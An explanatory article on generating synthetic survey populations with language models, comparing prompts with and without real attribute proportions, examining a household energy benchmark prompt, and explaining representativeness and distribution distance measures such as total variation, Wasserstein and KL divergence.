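# Generating synthetic survey populations with language models, and whether supplying attribute proportions makes them more representative

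## What does it mean for a language model to generate a survey population?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can generate a table of invented people. A researcher describes a survey, lists its questions and the permitted answers, and asks for, for example, 200 rows. The model returns 200 respondents, each with a sex, an age, a job status, a region and any other attributes the researcher requested. Each row is a synthetic record, and the rows together make up a synthetic survey population. Researchers hope these tables will resemble a real population closely enough to stand in for it in some kinds of work.

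In zero-context generation, the prompt only describes the survey and its variables. In context-enhanced generation, it also gives the real shares of some attributes, for example that 54 percent of the population are women and 46 percent are men. Adding these shares should make the generated population more representative, but how much it can help depends on which features of a population the shares determine.

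### What a survey file contains

A survey file has a row for each respondent (or household) and a column for each attribute. For example, the U.S. Census Bureau runs the American Community Survey every year and releases microdata, a large sample of the anonymized rows. One example row in the Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021) has the code "P" for a person record, a serial number for the housing unit, and the number 02, which identifies one person living there. A person record has about 250 variables, according to the Bureau's *Introduction to the American Community Survey Public Use* microdata.

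Each row also has a weight, which is roughly the number of people it represents. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports that the 2019 file holds about 3.2 million people, so in a country of about 330 million a typical row represents about a hundred. A weight can also be zero. People in dormitories, prisons and other group quarters have a placeholder housing row, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Format of PUMS Files* lists its housing weight as zero, so that group quarters are not counted as homes.

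Weighting corrects a sample whose make-up differs from the population's. If a survey reached 60 women and 40 men from a population that is 52 percent women, each woman would get a weight of 0.87 (52 divided by 60) and each man a weight of 1.2 (48 divided by 40).

With more than one attribute, things get harder. Here is an invented population of 100 adults.

| | Employed | Retired | Other | Total |
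|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 13 | 13 | 52 |
| Men | 31 | 10 | 7 | 48 |
| Total | 57 | 23 | 20 | 100 |

The bottom row and the right-hand column are marginal distributions: the shares of the categories of one attribute taken alone. The six cells in the middle are the joint distribution, the share of every combination of the two attributes. (A conditional distribution looks inside one group. Among the 23 retired people 13 are women, or 57 percent.)

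Adding up the six cells gives the totals, but many different sets of cells can give the same totals. If 52 of 100 adults are women and 57 are employed, the number of employed women could be anything from 9 to 52.

Joint tables grow quickly as attributes are added. Pew Research Center supplies one for survey weighting that has 36 rows, one for each combination of two sexes, six age groups and three levels of education. Separate marginals for the same attributes take 11 numbers. Adding the fifty states increases the joint table to 1,800 rows and the marginals to 61 numbers.

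Raking weights a survey on several attributes without needing their full joint distribution. It adjusts the weights to match the known totals for one attribute, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. Pew Research Center calls it the most prevalent weighting method for public opinion surveys. The targets can also include part of the joint distribution if it is known. A worked example from Pew uses the marginal distribution of age together with the cross-classification of sex and education.

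A real survey file also differs from a generated one in how its records were selected, which no column shows. In a probability sample, every member of the population has some chance of selection. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, give this as the reason a small group can represent a much larger one. Synthetic records are not selected from a population. A prompt can tell a model to draw Americans at random, but the model has no list of Americans to draw from. So a claim that a synthetic population is representative has to rest on comparing it with real figures afterwards.

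### Filling in an answer, or inventing the whole table

"Simulating survey respondents" can refer to two different tasks. Zhao and colleagues, who published the LLM-S³ benchmark in September 2025, gave them separate names.

In partial attribute simulation, the model receives a real respondent's profile with an answer missing and has to predict that answer. For example, the model must predict whether a home uses natural gas from the household's record in the U.S. Residential Energy Consumption Survey, which includes the householder's age, education, employment and state. The survey data contain the true answer, so for multiple-choice questions Zhao and colleagues count how often the model gets it right. Accuracy varies widely between questions. GPT-4 Turbo was right 86 percent of the time about natural gas, a yes-or-no question. It was right 22 percent of the time about how Europeans would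 vote on a basic income, a question with five options, where blind guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

In full attribute simulation, the model writes every column of every row without starting from real respondents. No row has a true counterpart, so a synthetic retired woman in Ohio who heats her home with propane is neither correct nor incorrect. Researchers instead check figures such as the share of these women in the whole table, which can be very inaccurate. Zero-context and context-enhanced generation are both versions of this task.

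A little notation makes the difference clearer. Write *B* for a person's background attributes and *V* for an answer, such as a vote. Then

P(*V*, *B*) = P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*)

The joint distribution of backgrounds and answers, P(*B*, *V*), is the product of P(*B*), the composition of the population, and P(*V* | *B*), how people with a given background answer. Partial attribute simulation takes *B* from a real file and uses the model only for P(*V* | *B*). Full attribute simulation uses the model for both factors, and the model can get either wrong.

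Researchers take on the harder task of generating whole profiles mostly because they have no file of individual records. Statistical offices publish far more totals than records. The U.S. Census Bureau, for example, distinguishes its more than one thousand ready-made tables, which reach down to small areas, from microdata, which users can tabulate as they choose. A county planner may want to know how many part-time workers over 60 live alone without a car, but find no table that crosses those attributes. With no profiles to complete, the planner can't use partial attribute simulation, but can easily include the county's shares by age, sex and employment in a prompt. A researcher designing a survey that has not yet gone into the field is in much the same position.

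The model fills in every cell of the table, including the ones the planner could not look up. The planner cannot tell from the published totals alone whether the model's values for those cells are good estimates.

The case for generating a synthetic population of U.S. adults as a whole is weak, since anyone can download millions of real records. But researchers can properly check a generated joint distribution only where real records exist, so the tests mostly cover populations for which hardly anyone needs the method.

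### From silicon sampling to the two generation modes

The term "silicon sampling" comes from Argyle and colleagues' *Out of One, Many*, which went online in September 2022 and appeared in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They were concerned with the composition of the simulated population. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country, so a model trained on internet text has the wrong P(*B*) for, say, all eligible voters. Averages over that population would be off even if the model perfectly predicted how each group votes.

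Their solution was to take P(*B*) from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a major academic survey of U.S. voters. For each participant, they wrote a first-person backstory from the person's actual race, gender, age, ideology, party and other answers, then had GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, complete a sentence about that person's vote. Compared with the figure for the human respondents, the average probability of a Republican vote was 1.3 percentage points too low in 2012, 4.5 points too low in 2016 and 6.0 points too high in 2020. That is fairly close, but a person's party and ideology almost reveal their vote. Zhou and colleagues cite a follow-up in which GPT-3.5, without those two attributes, reached only slightly over 60 percent accuracy.

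Silicon sampling bases every backstory on a real person. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead used only the group-level distributions of eight attributes from the 2020 ANES. They drew a value for each attribute separately to create 5,441 artificial respondents, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered for each of them. Across ten repetitions, Biden's share of the vote was between 56.6 and 58.0 percent, compared with 58.9 percent among the real respondents. When the model was given the real respondents' own profiles, his share was 55.6 percent.

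Drawing each attribute separately discards the joint distribution. Party and ideology are strongly correlated in the United States, so independent draws produce conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans far more often than they occur in the real population. Surprisingly, the less realistic population gave the more accurate total, perhaps because some errors cancelled. A good match on one summary number is weak evidence that the individual records look like real people.

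In Sun and colleagues' method, ordinary random draws still determine the population's composition. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined what a model produces when it must also supply the composition. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, with no profile attached, and recorded the probability of each answer. The models favored whichever option was labeled A. After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options to remove this effect, the answers were close to evenly split almost regardless of the question, even where nearly all real people give the same reply. On average, the models were no closer to the census than to a uniform distribution, though instruction-tuned models (those with further training to follow requests) above 70 billion parameters showed some sign of improvement.

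In 2024, Zhou and colleagues came closer to the full task by having GPT-3.5 Turbo write 30 whole samples of 200 Americans each, with no proportions in the prompt. This is effectively zero-context generation, though they don't call it that. The samples were lopsided in places but far from uniform, so the finding about single multiple-choice questions does not automatically apply to tables written by a model.

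Zhao and colleagues then explicitly compared prompts without real distributions, which they called "zero-context", and prompts with them, which they called "context-enhanced". They used four of the eleven public datasets in LLM-S³ for full attribute simulation: the General Social Survey of American attitudes, the Residential Energy Consumption Survey, a survey of young people's tastes and habits, and usage data from the video app Trell. They ran each dataset under both conditions. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two small Llama models, all from before 2025.

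The approaches differ mainly in what the researcher must already have and in how the background attributes get into the records.

| Method | What the researcher needs | Source of the background attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon sampling | Individual records | Real respondents, one by one |
| Random silicon sampling | Group-level shares | Random draws, one attribute at a time |
| Zero-context generation | A description of the survey | The model |
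| Context-enhanced generation | A description and some real shares | The model, with those shares in its prompt |

Context-enhanced generation and random silicon sampling can start from the same published proportions. In random silicon sampling, code assigns attributes to the records according to those proportions. Context-enhanced generation only includes the proportions in the prompt, and the model may not reproduce them.

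### What people want these populations for

The most modest use is testing whether analysis code runs before the real data arrive, which takes only a synthetic table with the right columns and plausible values. Argyle and colleagues go further and suggest using silicon samples to try out question wordings, choose between measures and draft analysis plans before paying for human samples. Some planning tasks need more realistic data. For example, the number of people a survey needs depends on how much answers vary, and Zhou and colleagues list several studies in which model answers varied much less than human ones. A researcher who sized a survey from such data would probably recruit too few people.

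A second proposal is to explore scenarios by replacing the supplied age distribution with the one forecast for 2040, generating the population again, and seeing what else changes. Synthetic populations could also provide the input for simulations of traffic, epidemics or energy demand, which need a list of individual people or households. These simulations depend heavily on the joint distribution of attributes. For example, heating demand in a cold winter depends on how many poor households live in large, old, badly insulated homes. A synthetic population could have the right numbers of poor households and old homes but the wrong number of poor households living in old homes.

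Zhao and colleagues present both of their tasks as diagnostic and exploratory tools, and explicitly not as replacements for collecting data from people. Some of the industry has larger ambitions. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Recht (2026) describes "multiple hot startups" and hundreds of research papers on silicon samples, and admits to being confused about why anyone thinks they are a good idea. Recht separates measuring public opinion from forecasting a countable outcome, such as an election result. A forecaster doesn't need to talk to anybody, and Recht considers language models excellent at prediction. Recht sees the academic disagreements as being about measurement and what a made-up "person with demographics" is supposed to represent.

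## What is in each prompt, and what do the proportions leave the model to guess?

Zhao and colleagues define each mode of generation with a formula. In zero-context generation, a synthetic record *x* comes from

*x* ~ Pθ(*X* | *C*, *S*)

In context-enhanced generation, it comes from

*x* ~ Pθ(*X* | *C*, *S*, P(*A*))

*X* is the full set of attributes in a record, such as sex, age, state and yearly electricity use, so both formulas describe joint distributions. The sign ~ means that *x* is a draw from the distribution on its right. θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training has set and that hold whatever the model has absorbed about households. The terms after the bar are the contents of the prompt:

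- *C* is the description of the survey, for example "U.S. households in 2022".
- *S* is the list of variables and their allowed values, for example a set of employment categories, or a range of 500 to 15,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for a year's electricity.
- P(*A*) is the real proportions of some attributes *A*.

P(*A*) can include conditional distributions as well as marginal ones. Zhao and colleagues mention age and gender groups by state as a possibility, but every figure in their published prompt is the share of one attribute taken alone.

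The notation makes the proportions look more binding than they are. In statistics, a condition normally restricts the possible outcomes. For example, the distribution of age among retired people includes only retired people. Here, P(*A*) is text that the model reads before it writes, and the formula doesn't make the share of women in the output equal the share in the prompt. For the shares to match, the probabilities of all the records in each category *a* of a supplied attribute would also have to add up to P(*a*). Whether a given model meets this requirement has to be tested by experiment.

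The formulas also describe one record at a time, but the prompts ask for records in batches, so a record can depend on the ones before it.

### The household energy prompts

Zhao and colleagues published one example pair of prompts, for the U.S. Energy Information Administration's Residential Energy Consumption Survey (RECS). The two prompts have the same background text and output format, and most of their question is the same.

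The background text, which is the *C* of the formula, describes a nationally representative survey that began in 1978 and covers electricity, natural gas, propane and fuel oil. It then gives details of the 2015 survey, which reached over 5,600 households representing about 118.2 million homes. However, the questions are about energy use in 2020, and the benchmark's real data come from the 2020 survey of 18,496 households. Both prompts contain this mismatch, so it should not favor either mode.

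Both prompts then tell the model to act as a data scientist and socioeconomic analyst. The zero-context prompt tells it to rely on general knowledge, says that no distributional information will follow, and asks for a nationally representative set of homes. The context-enhanced prompt replaces these instructions with a request for "plausible and consistent combinations of features" that fit four lists of proportions.

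| Attribute | Supplied shares |
|---|---|
| Sex | Female 0.5408, male 0.4592 |
| Age | 0.0868 aged 18–30, 0.1503 aged 31–40, 0.1496 aged 41–50, 0.1848 aged 51–60, 0.2087 aged 61–70, 0.1574 aged 71–80, 0.0623 aged 81–90 |
| Employment | Full-time 0.4706, part-time 0.0868, not employed 0.1166, retired 0.3261 |
| State | Alabama 0.0131, Alaska 0.0168, ... Delaware 0.0077, ... Wyoming 0.0103 |

The question is then nearly the same in both modes. The model has to predict each household's total electricity use, total electricity cost and total energy cost.

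Finally, the prompt asks for 100 batches of 20 rows, or 2,000 households in all. It tells the model to announce the end of each batch but also to show nothing except the data, which are hard instructions to follow together. Each row must have the format [KWH, DOLLAREL, TOTALDOL], the survey's names for the three energy figures. A row might be [9300, 1260, 1900].

This format has no column for sex, age, employment or state. The model receives the real share of retired householders but returns energy figures, so nobody can count how many of the 2,000 households are retired. The model could even ignore the lists and write 2,000 plausible sets of bills without inventing any households, and the output would look the same. The format also falls short of full attribute simulation as defined. Adding the four columns would solve the problem and let researchers check whether, for example, the generated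 Alaskans use more energy than the generated Hawaiians.

The prompts for the two modes also differ in more than the proportions. Only the context-enhanced prompt names the four attributes and asks for combinations that make sense together. Mentioning states and retirement in the prompt could lead a model to vary its households more, even without proportions, so a difference in scores between the modes can't be credited to the proportions alone. A third prompt that named the attributes but left out their proportions would separate the two effects.

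### Shares of the sample or of the country

The supplied shares come from real data, but the state shares describe the survey's sample rather than the United States. The *RECS derived variable codebook*, an appendix to an online book on survey analysis, lists the number of sampled households in each state. Of the 18,496 households, 143 (0.0077) are in Delaware and 1,152 (0.0623) are in California. All nine state shares printed in the example prompt match the shares calculated from these raw counts.

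California had about 12 percent of the country's people in the 2020 census, almost twice its share in the prompt. Wyoming had less than 0.2 percent, about a sixth of its prompt share. Surveys often sample small states more heavily so that each has enough households for its own estimates, then use weights to correct the national figures. The prompt gives the shares before this correction. In one set of weights in the RECS file, the median household stands for about 6,100 homes and the most heavily weighted one for about 30,000.

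So a model that followed the state list exactly would generate far too many Alaskans for a nationally representative population, though it would still match the unweighted survey file. Whether this is an error depends on the reference distribution, but a researcher who wants the synthetic population to represent the United States should supply weighted shares.

(The printed list also skips Arizona, which alphabetical order would place between Alaska and Arkansas. Arizona has 495 sampled households, more than most states.)

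### What the other datasets received

RECS is the only one of the four datasets for which the supplied attributes were mainly demographic.

| Dataset | Supplied attributes | Target attributes |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | Military, crime, education | Views on the environment, health and big cities |
| Trell video app | Age group, city tier, duration, creation, average completion | Content views, and videos watched per day on weekdays and weekends |
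| Young People Survey | More than two dozen tastes in music and film | Liking for action films, documentaries, thrillers and comedies |
| RECS | Sex, age, employment, state | Electricity use and total energy cost |

The General Social Survey asks people whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a series of problems. The three target attributes are certainly answers from this series, and the three supplied attributes, "education", "military" and "crime", appear to be as well. "Education" could mean the respondent's schooling, but that is unlikely given the other two.

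Proportions of this kind can help in a different way from demographic ones. In the notation of the previous section, the share of people giving an answer *V* is

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*)

where the sum runs over all the combinations of background attributes *B*. Demographic shares help with P(*B*), the composition of the population. But suppose that a prompt gives the share of Americans who think the country spends too little on education. A model could infer that many also want more spending on health, without any better idea of who the respondents are. An improvement on the General Social Survey would therefore say little about the value of demographic shares. A county planner usually has figures for age, sex and employment, and rarely has the county's views on military spending.

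None of the prompts for the four datasets included income shares, although Zhao and colleagues use income to explain both modes. They illustrate zero-context generation with a model that infers how income brackets relate to electricity spending. For context-enhanced generation, they mention the correlation between education and income. They also describe adding an average age of 45.2 and the shares of Democrats and Republicans to a prompt about the American National Election Studies, which is not one of the four datasets they used for this task. The experiments do not directly test the effect of supplying income or party shares.

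### What the shares leave open

The shares of two attributes do not determine how many people have both, as with the employed women in the earlier table. If half of a population is female and 30 percent has a high income, high-income women could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent of the population. If sex and income were unrelated, the figure would be 15 percent.

In general, if a share *p* of the population has one attribute and a share *q* has another, the share with both lies between two limits:

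max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

The limits are close together when both attributes are very common. If 90 percent of homes have a refrigerator and 90 percent have a television, between 80 and 90 percent have both. For most demographic attributes, the limits are wide. In the RECS lists, 33 percent of householders are retired and 39 percent are 50 or younger. Both figures could be true even if every retired householder were 50 or younger.

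Code that drew age and employment separately from the RECS lists would make about 2.8 percent of householders, or 57 of the 2,000, both retired and under 31. A language model should produce almost none, because the large amount of text it was trained on reflects when people usually retire. This is the best argument for having a model fill in the joint distribution.

But the model may exaggerate the links between attributes such as age and employment. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that models given sparse information strongly tend to reduce real variety to simplified types. In a table of households, this could mean too few 75-year-olds who still work full-time or 45-year-olds who have retired from the army. Drawing each attribute independently has the opposite effect,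 making unusual combinations too common, but a table with either error can still match the supplied proportions perfectly.

The two shares for sex must add up to 1, so one determines the other and the list contains one free number. Likewise, the seven age groups give six free numbers, the four employment categories three, and the state list 50 if it covers the fifty states and the District of Columbia, for a total of 60. The full joint table of the four attributes has 2 × 7 × 4 × 51 = 2,856 cells, or 2,855 free numbers, so the model has to fill in the remaining 2,795.

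None of the 60 numbers is about energy. If a researcher added electricity use to the table in five bands, the table would have 14,279 free numbers, and the lists would still determine only 60.

The count overstates the difficulty for some purposes. If a household's electricity use is a base amount plus separate amounts for its state, the householder's age and employment, the national average depends only on the marginal distributions, however the attributes combine. Supplying proportions could work well for averages of this kind, provided the model correctly estimates how much each attribute adds. The spread of electricity use also depends on how the attributes combine. If those that raise consumption tend to occur in the same households, more households will have very high use, but the marginal distributions don't show whether these attributes occur together.

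### Twenty rows at a time

Generating the records in small batches makes the proportions harder to follow. Delaware's share of 0.0077 comes to 0.15 households in a batch of 20, but a batch can only contain whole households. If households were drawn at random, about 86 percent of batches would have none from Delaware, and the full 2,000 rows would have about 15.

To reproduce this, a model would have to include Delaware in roughly one batch in seven. If each batch is a separate request, the model has no record of how many Delaware households it has already written, so it would have to include them at random with the right probability. If it writes all the batches in one response, it could in principle keep count, but it would have to do so across thousands of numbers and 51 categories.

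A model might make each batch a miniature of the country by giving one row to each of the 20 states with the largest shares. Each batch would look reasonable, but the other 31 categories, with about 41 percent of the sampled households, would never appear, even in 100 batches.

Sex is much easier, since 11 women in every 20 rows gives 55 percent, close to the supplied 54. Exact quotas would still make the batches too alike, because random batches of 20 would usually contain between 6 and 15 women. That does no harm if the researcher only looks at the pooled table.

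Larger batches would help with rare categories. A batch of 1,000 would contain about eight Delaware households. But longer outputs leave more room for a model to stop early, and some of the models in the benchmark already returned fewer rows than requested.

At 2,000 rows, the whole run is too small to represent the joint distribution, whatever the batch size. Even if every household fell in a different cell, 856 of the 2,856 cells would be empty. A researcher could check broad groups such as retired women in the South, but not retired women in their sixties in each state.

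### Other kinds of context

Proportions suit attributes with a few categories. For numerical attributes, researchers often supply the mean, the range and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, these figures for 6,166 surgery patients at a hospital in Seoul, along with proportions for categories such as sex and type of operation. They asked it for a table with the same number of patients.

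One result shows what such figures leave out. The prompt gave means and spreads for height and weight separately, and GPT-4o had to calculate each patient's body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters). Average height and weight were almost exactly right, but average BMI was 23.6, compared with 23.3 among the real patients. This was the only statistically significant difference among the 13 variables.

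That looks like a small error, but GPT-4o very probably made a larger one by generating heights and weights independently. Tall people tend to be heavier. Pairing heights and weights at random produces too many short, heavy people and tall, thin people, which raises the average BMI for these patients to about 23.6, the same as in the generated table. It increases the spread of BMI even more. The confidence intervals that Barr and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 5.2 in the generated table and 3.6 in the real one. The researchers did not directly test relationships between variables, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the method preserves them.

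*Zero-shot generation of synthetic neurosurgical data with large language models* (2025) describes a prompt that avoids this problem by having GPT-4o generate BMI first and then a height and weight that match it. This works when the researcher knows which combination matters. The same prompt gives the mean and spread of some columns on a logarithmic scale, which suits skewed data, where a few values are much larger than the rest. Electricity use is skewed in this way, so a plain mean and standard deviation would describe it badly. The median household in the RECS sample used about 9,300 kWh in 2020 and the highest about 184,000, far above the 15,000 that Zhao and colleagues give as an example of an upper limit.

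Another option is to supply the relationships between variables. The prompts in *Generative adversarial networks vs large language models* (2025) include correlations between pairs of variables as well as means, standard deviations and ranges. For most datasets, they leave out correlations weaker than 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also label the columns X1, X2 and so on, so that the model cannot recognize the dataset or draw on what it knows about the variables. This isolates the model's ability to follow statistics, but survey generation depends on the model knowing what the variables mean. A model that sees only "X1: 0.3261" cannot know that X1 is retirement and goes with old age.

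For categories, the equivalent of a correlation is a cross-tabulation. A table of age by employment has 28 cells and 27 free numbers, compared with nine in the two separate lists. The 18 extra numbers would give the model the exact number of retired people in each age group, and statistical offices often publish such tables. Supplying all six two-way tables for the RECS attributes would settle 587 of the 2,855 free numbers, about ten times as many as the separate lists do. However, the table of age by state alone would add 357 cells to the prompt, and the model would have to match all six tables at once.

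Sidorenko (2025), in *A Note on Statistically Accurate Tabular Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, writes that existing methods struggle to preserve complex dependencies, particularly between categorical variables. Sidorenko proposes asking the model for probabilities instead of finished values, then generating the data from those probabilities. The estimates can be wrong, but they are explicit, so a researcher could compare them with published figures before generating any records.

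Example rows taken from real records show how a whole set of attributes goes together, including combinations that nobody thought to tabulate. But a few rows are a tiny sample, and their composition can influence the output. In a partial attribute simulation of how Americans travel, Zhao and colleagues changed the mix of examples in the prompt. The model gave answer 2 in 82 percent of cases when all the examples had that answer, and in 58 percent when none did. Example rows also require real records, which many users of these methods don't have.

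*SynLLM* (Ilaty, Shirazi and Homayouni, 2025) compared four kinds of prompt on medical data about diabetes, stroke and cirrhosis, using 20 open models. One prompt contained up to five example rows. Another described each variable in words. A third added means, ranges, category frequencies and selected correlations to those descriptions. The last contained logical rules, such as that a pregnant patient must be female. Such rules exclude impossible records but do not specify how common the possible ones are.

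No kind of context was best for every model and dataset. The prompts with and without statistics are the closest parallel to context-enhanced and zero-context generation. Ilaty and colleagues report quality scores for both in 44 combinations of model and dataset. Adding the statistics raised the score in 20 combinations, lowered it in 20 and left it unchanged in four. On the cirrhosis data, Zephyr 7B's score rose from 0.66 to 0.86, while OpenChat 3.5's fell from 0.98 to 0.72. The even split may not hold for current models, because those tested are mostly small and older and the score averages several different measures, but the results do show that extra statistics can make a model's output worse.

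### The comparison with rejection sampling

Zhao and colleagues suggest that, in context-enhanced generation, the model might internally refine its proposals repeatedly until they fit the supplied distributions, "akin to a learned rejection sampling algorithm".

Rejection sampling is a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. Suppose a program proposes equal numbers of households headed by women and by men, and the target is 54.08 percent headed by women. It keeps every household headed by a woman and keeps each one headed by a man with probability 0.849, which is 0.4592 divided by 0.5408. Out of 1,000 proposals, it keeps about 500 households headed by women and 425 headed by men, so women head 54 percent of them. The method is guaranteed to reach the target in the long run, as long as the proposals include every kind of household and the program has the probability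 of each kind under both distributions.

A language model that writes a table directly produces the text piece by piece, and a row it has written stays in the output. The supplied proportions may change which rows it tends to write, but it has no visible step for discarding a household because the table already has too many men, and the finished table may not match the target. The RECS lists also don't define a complete target, since many different joint distributions fit them.

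The word "learned" can also be read more loosely, to mean that training has given the model some internal process with a similar effect. This is possible, and it could be tested. Rejecting some of the men changes the number of men but not what the remaining men are like. If a model did something equivalent, raising the supplied share of women from 54 to 70 percent would change the sex ratio of the output to match, but average electricity use among women and among men would stay the same. If those averages also shifted, the comparison would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues ran no experiment of this kind, and their existing RECS output can't be used to check because it has no column for sex.

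## How is the representativeness of a generated population judged?

Researchers can judge representativeness by several standards, and a generated table can meet one while failing another. The easiest to check is whether the table's marginal distributions match those of the target population.

A stricter standard is that the joint distribution matches. The invented population of 100 adults in the first section had 26 employed women, 31 employed men, 13 retired women and 10 retired men. Suppose a model generates 36 employed women, 21 employed men, 3 retired women and 20 retired men, with the correct number of people in every other group. The totals for sex and employment still match, but the generated population has twice as many retired men as the original and less than a quarter as many retired women.

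A table can also have the right demographic make-up but the wrong opinion figures, for example if a model gives older women the opinions of young men. *Synthia* (2025), which describes a way of building personas from social media data, treats composition and opinions as separate checks. It first matches the personas to the demographic make-up of the people who answered a Pew survey, then compares the personas' opinions with the respondents'.

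The last standard is that the table leads to the same conclusions as real data would. Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, separate results that generalize "in estimate" from results that generalize "in interpretation". One of their examples is an experiment in which an antiviral drug reduced the amount of coronavirus in mice with human lung tissue. It is reasonable to expect the drug to help people too, but not by the same amount. Likewise, a generated table might correctly show that renters worry more about energy bills than homeowners do, but put both figures 15 points too high. That table would be good enough for deciding which group to interview first, but not for setting a budget.

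In machine learning, "representative" often means that the data include all the relevant kinds of case, which is called coverage. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviewed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. The dataset's creators appealed to coverage in 93 of them, and to a miniature population with the right proportions in only 25 (a paper could do both). A table with one household from every state has good coverage but the wrong proportions, because it has as many households from Wyoming as from California.

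### Balanced samples and random samples

Survey researchers also call a sample representative because of how they selected it. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected 2.4 million answers and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57 percent to 43, but Roosevelt won with 62 percent.

Kino Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, places this case in a long argument about what makes a sample trustworthy. Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who promoted sampling around 1900, wanted samples to be miniature populations and to come from a rational selection procedure. These aims can conflict, since a fair procedure sometimes produces a lopsided sample. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman gave priority to procedure. He called a sampling method representative if researchers could attach a range of error to every sample it might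 produce, and if those ranges failed to contain the true value no more often than a rate fixed in advance, whatever the population looked like.

This only works if the researcher knows each person's chance of selection. Langer Research, a polling firm, traces this point to two statisticians writing in 1945. A random sample of 1,000 people then has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A generated table of 1,000 rows involves no selection, so it has no margin of error in this sense. The model could be 20 points off, and generating another 9,000 rows would probably repeat the error. Real samples have a milder version of this problem. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) notes that no sample size can overcome bias in the sampling frame, the list from which researchers draw their sample.

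The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reserves words like "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people, and its *Code of Ethics* (2026) does not count AI-generated cases as participants. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) also lists a requirement to report how many human responses an estimate is based on.

Kino Zhao prefers the other half of Kiær's idea, that a sample is representative if it is balanced on all the relevant features, however the researchers obtained it. Random selection doesn't guarantee balance. The core sample of a large American mental health survey was 47.5 percent male when the population was 49.1 percent male, so the researchers gave the men more weight.

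*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes the assumption behind choosing a sample for its balance, which is that a sample that matches on some variables will match on others because the variables are correlated. This is probably the best defense of calling a generated table representative, but it applies less well there than it seems to. The assumption is somewhat reasonable for real people, because a researcher who recruits the right number of older women also gets their actual incomes, illnesses and opinions. In a generated table the model writes those too, so getting the ages right helps only to the extent that the model accurately reproduces what older women are like.

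Researchers also have to decide which features are relevant. For that American survey, the researchers adjusted for sex, age, marital status, race, education, region and how urban an area was. For similar surveys, a German team adjusted for sex, age, marital status and employment, and an Australian team made no adjustments.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Suppose 30 percent of the adults in a town are aged 18 to 39, 50 percent are 40 to 64, and 20 percent are 65 or over. A model generates three tables of 100 people.

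| | 18–39 | 40–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Table A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Table B | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Table C | 40 | 60 | 0 |

Write *P* for the real distribution and *Q* for the generated one. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*i*) − *Q*(*i*)|

For Table A, this distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10. It is the share of records that would have to change for the table to match, here 10 out of 100. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no category in common.

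Table B also has a TVD of 0.10, because TVD treats every wrong category as equally wrong. Its error is arguably milder, though, since ten people who should be 65 or over are middle-aged in Table B but young in Table A.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the categories are. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe the usual picture, in which each distribution is a pile of earth and the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Ten people have to move two categories in Table A, which gives 0.20, and one category in Table B, which gives 0.10. For ordered categories, a quicker method is to add up the gaps between the cumulative shares. In Table A, 40 percent are under 40 instead of 30, and 90 percent are under 65 instead of 80, so the sum is again 0.20.

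The Wasserstein distance suits age, income and electricity use. For an attribute like employment status, the researcher would have to decide how far "retired" is from "part-time", and the result would depend on that choice. The measure also doesn't distinguish a small error about many people from a large error about a few. Placing twenty people in the neighboring age group would also give 0.20.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, uses ratios instead of differences:

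KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) × log₂(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*))

For Table A, the three terms are 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.40) = −0.125, 0, and 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.10) = 0.200, which sum to 0.075. Swapping the real and generated distributions gives 0.066. The order matters because the formula weights each ratio by the first distribution. KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) becomes large when the generated table lacks people who exist in reality, while KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) becomes large when it contains people who are very rare in reality, such as retired 19-year-olds.

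Table C has nobody aged 65 or over, so calculating its KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) involves dividing by zero, and the result is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by giving empty categories a tiny share. Table C's divergence is about 1.27 if that share is one in a thousand, and about 3.27 if it is one in a million. The difference comes entirely from the arbitrary choice of share. This problem will be common in small tables with many categories, like the batches of 20 households, most of which have nobody from Delaware.

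Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing both distributions with their average, *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*):

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms, and swapping the two distributions doesn't change it. Because of this symmetry, it can't show whether the generated population leaves out people found in the real one or adds people who aren't.

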